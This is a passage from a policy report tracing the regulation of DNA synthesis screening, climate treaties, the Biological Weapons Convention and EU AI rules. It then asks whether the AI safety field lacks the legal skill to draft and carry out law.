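The newest rules cover companies that sell synthetic DNA. These companies make DNA from a sequence the customer sends, so a person who wants a dangerous virus may not need to steal one. Companies began to check orders after scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to software that private groups wrote in the mid-2000s for voluntary use. Federal advice came later, when HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009) announced draft recommendations for suppliers, which were not binding either.

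To screen an order, software compares it with a database of known sequences. If the closest match for any stretch is dangerous, the company checks who the customer is and why they want it. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, until October 2026 the government counted a sequence as dangerous only if its best match was an agent that federal law already regulated. Screening therefore had the same gaps as the select agent list.

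The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House science office (OSTP), first made screening a condition of federal research funding. Funded researchers would have to buy only from suppliers that screened. The May 2025 order sent that framework back for revision too, and a new policy appeared on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes how it works. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Desktop DNA printers must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized.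 NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screeners by trying to get past them. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

It binds buyers with federal life sciences grants, and it reaches suppliers only through those buyers. A company that sells only to private customers can skip the checks and charge less. Major American suppliers have therefore endorsed a law that would cover the whole market, much as American CFC makers came to prefer an international rule to one that bound them alone. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which researchers and former White House officials signed in June, also called for mandatory screening.

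Congress has two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. Both will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. The NTI paper recommends that Congress merge them and direct the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year and review those rules every two years. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggests that Congress could extend the select agent statutes to cover synthesis, which would build on an existing inspection system. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026), Hopkins warns that the industry whose support makes a law possible could also capture the regulator. But she thinks a rule on access to the American market could spread screening to other countries without a treaty.

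### Was it wise to let biologists write the rules?

The best argument for self-made rules is that NIH had detailed, working rules sixteen months after Asilomar, while Congress spent two years on bills and passed none. The people who wrote the rules understood how the experiments differed, and could relax the rules by publishing a notice when the first fears proved exaggerated. Even Dworkin, who was critical of the procedure, thought that ordinary legal institutions learn about new science too late and cannot control it across borders.

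He still concluded that a meeting like Asilomar made a poor model. It could not bind anyone, its consensus was partly an illusion because the dissenters had stayed home, and nobody there considered whether the research should happen at all. He also thought that scientists who regulate themselves can never answer the charge of a conflict of interest, even if they behave well. At Asilomar their self-interest probably made the rules stricter, since they feared lawsuits and legislation. Once the bills were dead, the same self-interest gave them a reason to relax the rules. NIH, which exists to promote the research it was policing, did relax them, though the evidence also supported doing so.

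Safety rules could also have been fast and flexible under a statute. Britain's notification rule and the select agent law both leave the technical details to experts who can revise them, and both apply to people with no government grant. Cambridge did the same with a city ordinance. In 1977, American biologists defeated a proposed legal duty that would have applied to everyone, and the United States still has no such duty for most laboratory work.

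They also gave up some protection for themselves, because a president can rewrite funding conditions without a vote in Congress. The order of May 2025 discarded years of work on the 2024 policy a day before that policy was due to take effect. In 1977 the American Society for Microbiology (now called ASM) helped keep the regulation of research out of a statute. In July 2026 it was protesting to CIDRAP about a ban that the executive branch had imposed through grants.

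## When has scientific agreement failed to produce binding rules?

Scientific agreement was followed by at least some binding rules on ozone, nuclear testing and laboratory biology, but the law has lagged behind the science on climate change and biological weapons. In both of these cases scientists broadly agreed about the danger, and experienced treaty lawyers worked on the texts for years. Yet no worldwide treaty in force today caps any country's carbon dioxide emissions, and no inspectorate checks whether states obey the ban on biological weapons.

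### The IPCC

The World Meteorological Organization and UNEP set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, a year after the Montreal conference. Governments nominate its scientists, who assess published research. Each report comes with a short summary for policymakers, which government delegates approve line by line and by consensus, often after several nights of argument. The scientists who wrote the underlying chapters attend and can reject wording that contradicts those chapters.

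This procedure makes it hard for a government to disown the findings later, because its own delegates agreed to every sentence. It also gives each government a chance to weaken them. In Madrid in November 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait opposed a sentence that attributed some of the observed climate change to people. The draft had described an "appreciable" human influence on the climate, and the meeting tried many other adjectives before settling on "discernible". In Berlin in 2014, governments cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, which bore on who should pay. David Victor, an American political scientist, and two other IPCC authors protested the cuts in *Science*.

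The IPCC may inform policy but may not recommend it. It therefore could not advise negotiators on what to control, as the ozone scientists had done. Haas argued in 2004 that governments controlled the panel too tightly for it to work as an epistemic community. Its scientists did give lawyers one tool they could use directly, global warming potential, the counterpart of ODP. Negotiators adopted it in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol to add up emissions of different gases.

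### From targets to plans

Climate negotiators copied the ozone sequence of a framework convention followed by a protocol. Governments signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in June 1992. Its objective is to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but it sets no numerical limit. European governments wanted developed countries to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. President George H. W. Bush's administration refused a binding target, so the final text mentions the end of the decade in one paragraph and the aim of returning to 1990 levels in the next. No sentence requires countries to reach that level by that date.

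The Kyoto Protocol set individual, binding emissions limits for 38 developed countries for 2008 to 2012, averaging about 5 percent below 1990 levels, and let them trade allowances. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 million tonnes would have to cut an extra 130 million in the next period. But governments had not negotiated the next period's limits, so a country that had exceeded its limit could bargain for a looser one or refuse to take one. The Protocol also required an amendment before any penalty could be legally binding, and the parties never adopted such an amendment.

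The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0, in July 1997, against any agreement that limited developed countries' emissions without new commitments from developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Kyoto set no limits for China or India. The Clinton administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada ratified it, let its emissions climb far above its target, and announced in December 2011 that it would leave, which the Protocol allowed on a year's notice. Japan and Russia took no targets for the second period. The amendment that created that period entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

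The countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol for its first commitment period met their emissions limits, some by buying credits. Much of the reduction had already come from the collapse of Soviet-era industry. Worldwide, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by roughly half between 1990 and 2012.

In Paris in December 2015, governments gave up negotiating each other's targets. The Paris Agreement requires each party to submit a plan every five years and pursue measures aimed at achieving it, but does not require the party to succeed. On the last day, American lawyers noticed that a clause about developed countries' targets contained "shall" where they expected "should", which might have created a legal duty that needed the Senate's approval. The French hosts treated the word as a clerical error, and an official read out the correction shortly before the conference adopted the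 text.

President Obama could therefore join the Paris Agreement on his own authority, and President Trump could leave it the same way. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. That month Trump also ordered withdrawal from the IPCC and from the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved. Even the duty to submit a plan has proved weak. Only about a dozen of the 195 parties met the February 2025 deadline for the latest round of plans, and the compliance committee cannot punish the others.

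The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has since found that states have more climate duties under international law than these texts suggest. A campaign that Pacific law students began in 2019 led Vanuatu to seek an advisory opinion through the UN General Assembly. In July 2025 the judges unanimously advised that a party's plan must reflect its highest possible ambition, and that the party must take measures capable of achieving the plan's goals. They also concluded that customary law obliges every state, including those outside the climate treaties, to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that breaches this duty may owe compensation if the injured country can show a sufficient causal link between the breach and the harm. The opinion is not binding, but lawyers can cite it in national courts.

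### The American route through an old statute

American advocates also tried to use an existing law. In 1999 a group of private organizations petitioned the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Joseph Mendelson, a lawyer at a small nonprofit, wrote the petition, relying on section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act. That section requires the EPA to set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that in its judgment contributes to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare" (quoted in the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation*, 2026). Congress had used nearly the same test for the ozone layer.

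The EPA refused to regulate greenhouse gases, partly because it thought regulation unwise at the time. In *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. The agency could decline to regulate them only if it found that they do not contribute to climate change, or if it reasonably explained why it could not or would not decide whether they do.

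In 2009 the EPA made its endangerment finding for greenhouse gases. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* explains that this requires finding both that the pollution may endanger health or welfare and that emissions from the regulated source contribute to it. Once the agency makes both findings, it has to regulate. It set the first greenhouse gas standards for cars in 2010. Companies challenged the finding, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 2012 and the Supreme Court left that ruling in place, according to Earthjustice's *Upholding EPA’s Global Warming Endangerment Finding*. Congress never ordered such rules. The House passed a climate bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate did not vote on it.

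In August 2025 the EPA proposed to repeal the finding, arguing that the science was too uncertain and that the agency lacked authority. Its scientific argument relied on a report by five scientists whom the Energy Department had recruited. Two environmental groups sued, and in January 2026 a federal court declared that the department had broken the law on open meetings, public records and balanced membership of advisory committees.

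The final rule, EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), appeared on 18 February and repealed every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles. Its reasons were mainly legal, as Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) notes, and drew on recent Supreme Court decisions that narrow the power of agencies. The EPA now reads the Clean Air Act as covering only pollutants with direct local or regional effects. It also argues that American vehicles emit too little to matter and that regulating them is costly and futile, so it did not have to refute climate science. If the courts accept this argument, later administrations could not regulate greenhouse gases under the Act either, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

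Health and environmental groups, two dozen states, eighteen young people and an electric vehicle association have sued. On 5 October 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the repeal or pause the case, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*. Jones (2026), in *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*, described the case as still pending on 19 November.

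Meanwhile, on 14 September the EPA repealed part of its carbon limits for power plants and proposed to rescind the findings behind the rest (EPA, *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants*). Federal lawyers, however, were asking the Supreme Court to block a suit by Boulder, Colorado, against oil companies, arguing that state courts would displace the EPA as the main climate regulator. An NRDC lawyer compared the agency's authority to Schrödinger's cat (Chemnick 2026, *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback*).

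The old statute's general wording let Mendelson bring a new danger under it without a new vote in Congress, but the same wording also made it easier for a hostile administration to interpret the statute as excluding that danger. A clause naming carbon dioxide would have been much harder to repeal. The climate movement had lawyers who could write one, but it did not have the votes in the Senate.

### A ban by purpose

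Biological weapons had fewer defenders. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, after advice from scientists including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. Its parties may not develop, produce or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. Because the ban depends on the holder's purpose, it also applies to organisms that nobody had made in 1972, such as horsepox rebuilt from ordered DNA.

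The drawback of a purpose test is that a plant growing anthrax for a vaccine looks much like one growing it for a bomb. A 1989 American law also relied on such a test, and prosecutors could not use it against Harris in the plague case because they had no proof that he wanted a weapon.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members hold vetoes. Russia made the only such complaint, in 2022, about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and lost the vote. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that held the official copies of the treaty, built the largest biological weapons program in history after signing it. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax spores and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat until 1992, when President Yeltsin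 admitted that the military was responsible. Two years later, Meselson and colleagues showed in *Science* that the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

### The protocol that failed

In 1991 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study verification from a scientific and technical standpoint. In 1992 and 1993 the group examined 21 measures, including satellite images, company declarations, sampling and continuous monitoring. It found that none would be enough alone but that some combinations could raise confidence that a state was complying. VEREX could not give a detection threshold like the one seismologists could give for explosions, because a few vials can seed a weapons-scale culture within days or weeks.

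Diplomats began negotiating a protocol in 1995. By March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a draft of about 210 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefense programs, highest-containment laboratories and certain other plants. A new organization would have made short visits to randomly selected declared facilities and investigated suspected violations.

On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and told the meeting that no change of wording could make it acceptable. His main objections were that the visits would not detect a determined cheat, that they would expose biodefense work and companies' trade secrets, and that the protocol could weaken export controls on dangerous materials. Negotiations stopped, and that December the United States tried to end the group's mandate.

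Evidence from Iraq supports part of the American case. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had far more access than the protocol would have allowed, yet Iraq hid its biological weapons program for four years. It passed off its main anthrax plant as an animal feed factory. But the inspectors eventually exposed the program, partly by noticing that Iraq had imported tonnes more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. So records and visits can turn up evidence when inspectors can go almost anywhere, though slowly.

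Historians and former negotiators disagree about why the protocol failed. Kenneth Ward, who had worked on the American side, argued in *The BWC Protocol: Mandate for Failure* (2004) that the task was impossible from the start. Amy Smithson of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, thought monitoring could work, but industry specialists she convened in 2001 judged the planned visits too short and too small. Supporters of the draft replied that American negotiators had insisted on weakening the visits, largely to protect the drug industry, and then rejected them as weak. Jez Littlewood's *The Biological Weapons Convention: A Failed Revolution* (2005) assigns blame more widely. China, Iran and others still disputed export controls, so the draft might have failed even with American support.

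Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans weapons by purpose, but it adds lists of chemicals, tonnage thresholds, declarations and routine inspections by an organization with about 500 staff. American chemical companies helped to work out those inspections and supported the treaty, while the main American drug makers' association opposed routine visits under the biological convention. A useful chemical arsenal also takes tonnes of agent, which are harder to hide than a few kilograms of spores. The ban by purpose therefore did not rule out verification, and the biology and the drug industry's opposition were bigger obstacles to verifying the biological convention.

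Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties but still no independent inspection body. A working group that the parties created in 2022 has been discussing compliance and verification again. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, wants any new measures to also cover AI-enabled risks and threats to agriculture.

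### What ozone had

| | Ozone, 1987 | Climate | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the rules | A small number of CFC makers, and their customers | Almost everyone who burns fuel, farms or clears land | Vaccine plants, universities and biodefense laboratories |
| Substitutes | In development | Costly in 1997, much cheaper now | Not needed for peaceful work, which stays legal |
| What can be measured | Tonnes made and traded | Fuel burned, fairly well; methane and forests, poorly | Very little from outside a building |
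| American industry | Backed international limits from 1986 | Mostly opposed Kyoto | Opposed routine visits |
| Main drafting weakness | Self-reporting | Kyoto: easy exit and a weak penalty. Paris: no duty to meet a target | No inspectors |

Haas writes in *Environment* that most environmental rules face the difficulty that a few well-organized industries bear the cost while the benefit is spread thinly over everyone else. For ozone, the benefits exceeded the costs by an unusually wide margin. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared official and academic estimates that put the Montreal Protocol's benefit to the United States at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, and its cost at $21 billion. The estimates for the Kyoto Protocol were $12 billion in benefits and $325 billion in costs. Economists have since raised their estimates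 of climate damage several times over, but most of the benefit of American cuts would still go to other countries.

Sunstein thought these sums largely explained American policy on both treaties. Other scholars give more weight to how the treaties were designed. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the Montreal Protocol's trade limits made it costly to stay outside, and that Kyoto had nothing similar. Victor had argued in *The Collapse of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001) that Kyoto's trading system required governments to hand out permits worth trillions of dollars under a treaty that any of them could leave. A better draft could have fixed some of this. But the senators voted 95 to 0 five months before there was a Kyoto text. They mainly objected to exempting developing countries from emissions limits, and those countries would not have joined without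 the exemption.

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway emphasize a campaign to manufacture doubt by a small group of scientists with ties to industry and conservative institutes, who kept telling the American public that the experts disagreed. The campaign probably delayed climate laws. Some of the same people had also attacked the ozone science, but they failed to stop the Montreal Protocol, which offered a much cheaper remedy.

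## Is the AI safety field short of legal skill?

The climate movement had experienced lawyers and still could not get a bill through the US Senate. Some people who work on AI safety think their field has a more basic problem, because too few of its members know how to write law or how companies carry it out. Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer, sees a shortage of the practitioners who will have to apply AI laws inside companies. Jason Green-Lowe, also a lawyer, sees a shortage of people who turn research into legal text and take it to legislators.

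### Who carries out the law

Hernandez is head of legal at EquiStamp, which runs safety evaluations of AI systems. She argues that AI safety researchers think of a law as finished when it passes, although someone in each company then has to work out what it requires and get colleagues to comply. That person is usually an in-house lawyer, a privacy officer or a compliance manager, and few of them have come across any AI safety research. Lawyers who can follow that research are already scarce, and nearly all of them go into policy work or help to write standards. Without allies among the practitioners, she expects companies to satisfy the wording of a law and defeat its purpose, at least until fines begin.

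Her main evidence is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which requires many organizations to appoint an independent data protection officer who reports to top management. In 2023, 25 supervisory authorities analyzed more than 17,000 responses about how this was working. They found officers with too few resources, too little expertise, conflicts of interest and no access to top management. Enforcement was also slow. Over six years the Irish regulator, which supervises many big American technology companies in Europe, imposed about €4.04 billion in fines and collected about €20 million.

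Privacy practitioners now handle AI too. In a survey by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, more than half of respondents designing AI governance were building it on their privacy programs. Hernandez wants to train these practitioners in AI safety because they already know how companies evade rules. She is helping to run a European seminar for them on frontier AI and law.

The GDPR evidence supports only part of this. A data protection officer can advise a company but cannot veto its decisions, and some privacy practitioners blame the law's failures on unclear guidance and weak enforcement. Companies have also delayed the largest Irish fines by challenging them in court. A course on AI safety would not give an officer more power or speed up the courts, but it might help her notice when a colleague has wrongly labeled a plan to deploy thousands of AI agents "low risk".

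### Ideas that nobody drafted

Green-Lowe led the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a lobbying group in Washington. In 2025 he used websites and some LinkedIn pages to sort the staff of American organizations that work on AI governance by job title. He counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He left out his own ten colleagues because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would have lowered the ratio to about 3.1.

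He did not publish the list of names, so nobody can check how he classified people. The count measures how many people take proposals to officials. It is not a direct measure of legal skill, because a lawyer could hold either kind of job.

Green-Lowe concluded that the field produces far more ideas than anyone is promoting, and he listed eleven "orphaned" policies that nobody had worked out in enough detail to adopt. One is the windfall clause, proposed by the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2020, under which an AI company would promise to give away a large share of its profits if they became enormous. The proposal included a schedule of rates, like tax brackets, but no wording that a company could put into its charter. Its lead author, Cullen O'Keefe, had trained as a lawyer, so a lack of legal training does not explain the missing wording.

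Another is a ban on small autonomous weapons. The computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested banning those that weigh less than 400 grams, which would stop swarms built to hunt people while still allowing weapons that destroy tanks. Green-Lowe noted that the figure seems to come from the St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which dealt with exploding bullets, and he wanted someone to find a number with a better technical basis. Argentina, Costa Rica, the Philippines and several other states submitted a draft protocol in Geneva in 2023, though Green-Lowe thought no government had written a treaty text. That forum works by consensus, so a draft cannot advance there without the major military powers.

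Green-Lowe's best argument for drafting comes from CAIP's own model bill. Congressional staff kept asking which department should house the new office it proposed. To answer, CAIP's staff had to study how the departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security were organized, and they talked to employees of NIST, the federal standards institute. NIST is not a regulator and did not want to host any enforcement of AI safety rules. Green-Lowe doubted that they would have learned this from a literature review. CAIP concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new regulatory office, and Senator Mitt Romney proposed one in December 2024.

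Green-Lowe wanted researchers to make decisions in their proposals. He thought legal wording was the easier part, because anyone can learn the style from a $50 textbook and legislators forgive small errors. The proposal "The government could require owners of advanced AI chips to register their location" leaves the details undecided. In his improved version, the Department of Energy hires three full-time agents to collect and analyze annual reports on the location of every chip of two named models, so a critic can ask whether three agents are enough.

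### The end of the Center for AI Policy

CAIP tried to fill the gap that Green-Lowe described. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* stated its purpose as turning policy ideas into legislative text and lobbying for them immediately. According to Green-Lowe, CAIP began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience, and later averaged about six full-time staff. In under two years, its staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their own bills. Some of the edits gave a safety office more power or moved a new duty to an agency able to carry it out. None of those bills passed, but that Congress passed very little.

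In 2025 Green-Lowe announced that CAIP would close within thirty days unless donors came forward, and it shut down later that year. A former colleague blamed both CAIP, for problems that included hiring too quickly and lacking technical expertise, and funders, for asking more of lobbying groups than of research groups. The tax code also makes fundraising harder, because Americans cannot deduct gifts to an organization like CAIP, whose main work is lobbying, and many foundations cannot make such gifts at all. The colleague guessed that about $20 million of the roughly $800 million spent on AI safety each year goes to direct advocacy, but gave wide ranges for both figures.

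### The field's own lawyers

Donors have been more willing to fund legal research. The largest body of work comes from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which published the article on misspecified rules that used the 55-mile speed limit as an example. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* traces the institute to Harvard Law School in 2019, where Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez started the Legal Priorities Project to find the most important subjects for legal research. They considered pandemics and institutional design before settling on AI. LawAI now has separate teams for American law and policy, EU law, and longer-range ideas such as AI agents that obey the law. It describes part of its work as turning "vague wish lists into concrete text", which is close to what Green-Lowe asked for.

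ProPublica's *Legal Priorities Inc*, which reproduces the institute's tax filings under its legal name, shows how quickly it grew.

| Year | Revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $156,000 | $50,000 |
| 2021 | $750,000 | $439,000 |
| 2022 | $1.46 million | $1.14 million |
| 2023 | $0.96 million | $1.12 million |
| 2024 | $7.85 million | $2.06 million |

At the end of 2024 it had $6 million in net assets, enough for nearly three years of spending at that year's rate. But its spending was only about 0.25% of the estimated $800 million for the whole field.

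LawAI's *Team* lists 25 people in 2026. Fourteen direct the institute or its programs or do research, including two visiting or non-resident fellows. The rest manage research, operations and communications. Most of the researchers have academic titles, which fits Hernandez's complaint, but the institute has also hired practitioners. Spencer Amdur litigated for the American Civil Liberties Union and the Justice Department before he joined, according to LawAI's *Spencer Amdur*. The institute also runs fellowships, a summer school and a forum in Cambridge, England. Former fellows have gone to the US government, the EU's AI Office, the British government's AI institute and AI companies. New Law Journal's *(Senior) Research Scholar*, a 2026 job notice, offered EU law specialists $100,000 to $175,000 for a one-year post.

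Law professors have organized separately. In August 2023 more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. Arbel and colleagues then announced a Center for Law & AI Risk, where scholars can discuss drafts of their papers, and the Center for AI Safety offered computing power to those who needed it. Arbel and colleagues argued that lawyers already know a version of the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The legal version is the principal-agent problem, in which someone who acts on your behalf may have different interests from yours.

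Campaign groups hire for political experience as well as legal knowledge. ARI's *Team* lists a former congressman, Brad Carson, as president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Senate chief of staff in charge of government affairs. None of CAIP's founders had a comparable background.

In October 2025 the group AI-Plans also tried to bring working lawyers and researchers together by holding a "law-a-thon" in London and online. Each team paired a lawyer with a technical researcher to prepare a risk assessment for a lawsuit against an AI company. Two days after registration opened, more than 45 lawyers had signed up, including a partner at a multinational firm and the lead counsel of an airline. The organizers had expected mostly students. They still needed at least 40 more technical researchers. Lawyers were easier to find than technical researchers in this case, but one event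 with its own recruiting channels is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

These figures show growing legal capacity in research and advice, and much less in lobbying, litigation and compliance. They don't include the number of lawyers in the field, which nobody seems to have counted.

### How technical experts wrote the EU's Code

The EU gave technical experts an unusual chance to write something close to law. Its AI Act of 2024 requires companies to document their general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. If a model poses a "systemic risk", the company must also assess and reduce that risk. Legislators added these provisions late and without enough detail, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. European standards bodies usually fill in such details, but they would have taken too long, so the Act called for a code of practice.

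The European Commission's AI Office appointed the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups from independent experts who had applied. The three groups whose work became the safety chapter were chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist; Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Alexander Peukert, a law professor, co-chaired the group on transparency and copyright.

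The chairs had legal help but not enough time. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mentions legal advice from the AI Office, and Winter was a legal adviser to the Code, according to LawAI's *Prof Christoph Winter*. Nearly a thousand people took part, and the first draft alone drew 354 written submissions. The chairs published their third draft on 11 March 2025, and the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gave participants until 30 March to comment. After criticism of that draft, the work paused while the AI companies were consulted again, according to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*. The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025, two months after the Act's deadline. It has twelve commitments, ten of them in the chapter on safety and security.

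Some of that chapter reads like ordinary regulation. It names four risks that every company with a systemic-risk model must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. It also sets deadlines for a first report after a serious incident, and officials can easily check whether a company met them. A company has two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

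The Code is much looser about how much risk is too much. Each company defines its own levels of risk in terms of what its model can do, explains why it chose them and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Companies must normally bring in outside evaluators, but are excused if their model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. *Regulating AI Agents* says that this leaves providers considerable discretion and that industry strongly influenced the text. Paul Nemitz, a former Commission official, and Amin Oueslati accused American companies of weakening the Code while the chairs were still drafting it.

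Better lawyers could have tightened some exceptions, but they could not have supplied the missing threshold. The ozone negotiators could write a number beside each chemical because scientists had agreed on how to measure its effect. The Code's drafters had no agreed measure of how likely a model is to escape human control, and no agreed level at which a company should stop.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the Code as voluntary, but the duties it covers are legally binding under the EU AI Act. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that refuse, as Meta did, have to show it another way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these duties up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. By contrast, the NIH could enforce its 1976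 guidelines only by withdrawing grants.

### Does ready-made text help a proposal pass?

If drafting were the main obstacle, groups that hand legislators finished bills should do better than groups that don't. The best evidence comes from US states, where the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of companies and mostly conservative legislators, has distributed model bills since the 1970s. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found that legislators relied on ALEC's text more when they had little time and few staff to develop their own bills, especially if they already sympathized with business. In many states legislators work part time and share a few aides, so a finished bill saves them research as well as drafting.

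In 2019 USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity used software to compare nearly a million state bills with known model bills. They found more than 10,000 bills from the previous eight years that legislators had copied almost entirely from model text. More than 2,100 of these, about a fifth, had become law. Copying gets many proposals introduced, but because state legislatures enact very roughly a fifth of all the bills they receive, these figures don't show that copied bills are more likely to pass than others. The copied bills are also not a fair sample, because groups offer model bills to legislators who already agree with them.

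The Uniform Law Commission allows a comparison between proposals drafted with similar legal skill. Its members are all lawyers, whom the states appoint to draft laws that every state can adopt. With a partner organization, it wrote the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales and other business dealings and which nearly every state has enacted. In 1999, after years of expert drafting, it finished the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, a set of rules for software licenses. Librarians, consumer groups and many state attorneys general thought the Act favored software companies. Only Virginia and Maryland adopted it, and a few other states passed laws to protect their residents from it.

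An AI safety group can therefore expect model text to achieve the most where legislators have the least help. But the leading American AI companies are mostly in California, whose full-time legislature has a large professional staff and its own drafting office. Congress has its own drafters as well. Besides its model text, ALEC has legislators as members, corporate money and conferences where legislators and corporate funders meet. CAIP had the text but few of the connections, and its best results came from editing bills that congressional offices had already decided to write.

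### Would more lawyers make AI safer?

Researchers arguably don't need to be good at wording bills, because professional drafters can repair the wording. But the House's drafters ask their clients whom the bill binds and who will enforce it, and CAIP could answer the second question only after it had talked to NIST. Some proposals also don't go through Congress. No public office drafts company charters for AI researchers, and the EU chose to have experts write the Code.

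A more serious objection is that if very powerful AI is a few years away, the decisions of a handful of companies will matter most, and training privacy officers at banks and airlines will come too late. Hernandez replies that these officers influence where money goes. A bank's lawyer who advises her client to use only the safest AI systems takes revenue from companies that neglect safety. That could work, but it would be slow, and the lawyer would have to be able to tell which system is safest. The objection is weaker against Green-Lowe's case. In 1945 the physicists had weeks to respond to the May-Johnson bill, and officials who want to act after an AI disaster may have as little time. A bill already argued over with staff and agencies would be more useful then.

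Some in the field worry that lawyers would do harm. They expect lawsuits and detailed rules to make AI companies' staff focus on what protects the company in court instead of on whether the system will stay safe as it grows more capable. Supporters of litigation answer that one could say this about suing any company. The critics think AI is a special case, because nobody yet knows how to standardize the safe development of very advanced systems and the courts have little experience with them. Supporters reply that the companies have no experience developing such systems safely either.

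The worry is reasonable where a rule would freeze today's methods or slow research down, as the select agent rules may have done. But a rule can allow methods to change, as Britain's 1978 notification rule for genetic work did. Writing such a rule takes more legal skill than writing a checklist.

Lawsuits, unlike voluntary safety work, also require each side to hand over relevant documents, which may include internal warnings and test results, in a stage called discovery. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, with support from the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology. Hernandez says that this case and similar ones have made it easier to talk to policymakers about stronger rules. Some safety researchers fear that backing such suits would end their good relations with the companies, where a few of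 their colleagues work and try to influence decisions from inside.

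## How can a law define a dangerous AI system?

A law that binds only dangerous AI systems needs a test to identify them. Nobody can measure danger directly, so drafters have to choose a proxy, such as the amount of computing a developer used or a score on an exam. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, examines how such choices go wrong.

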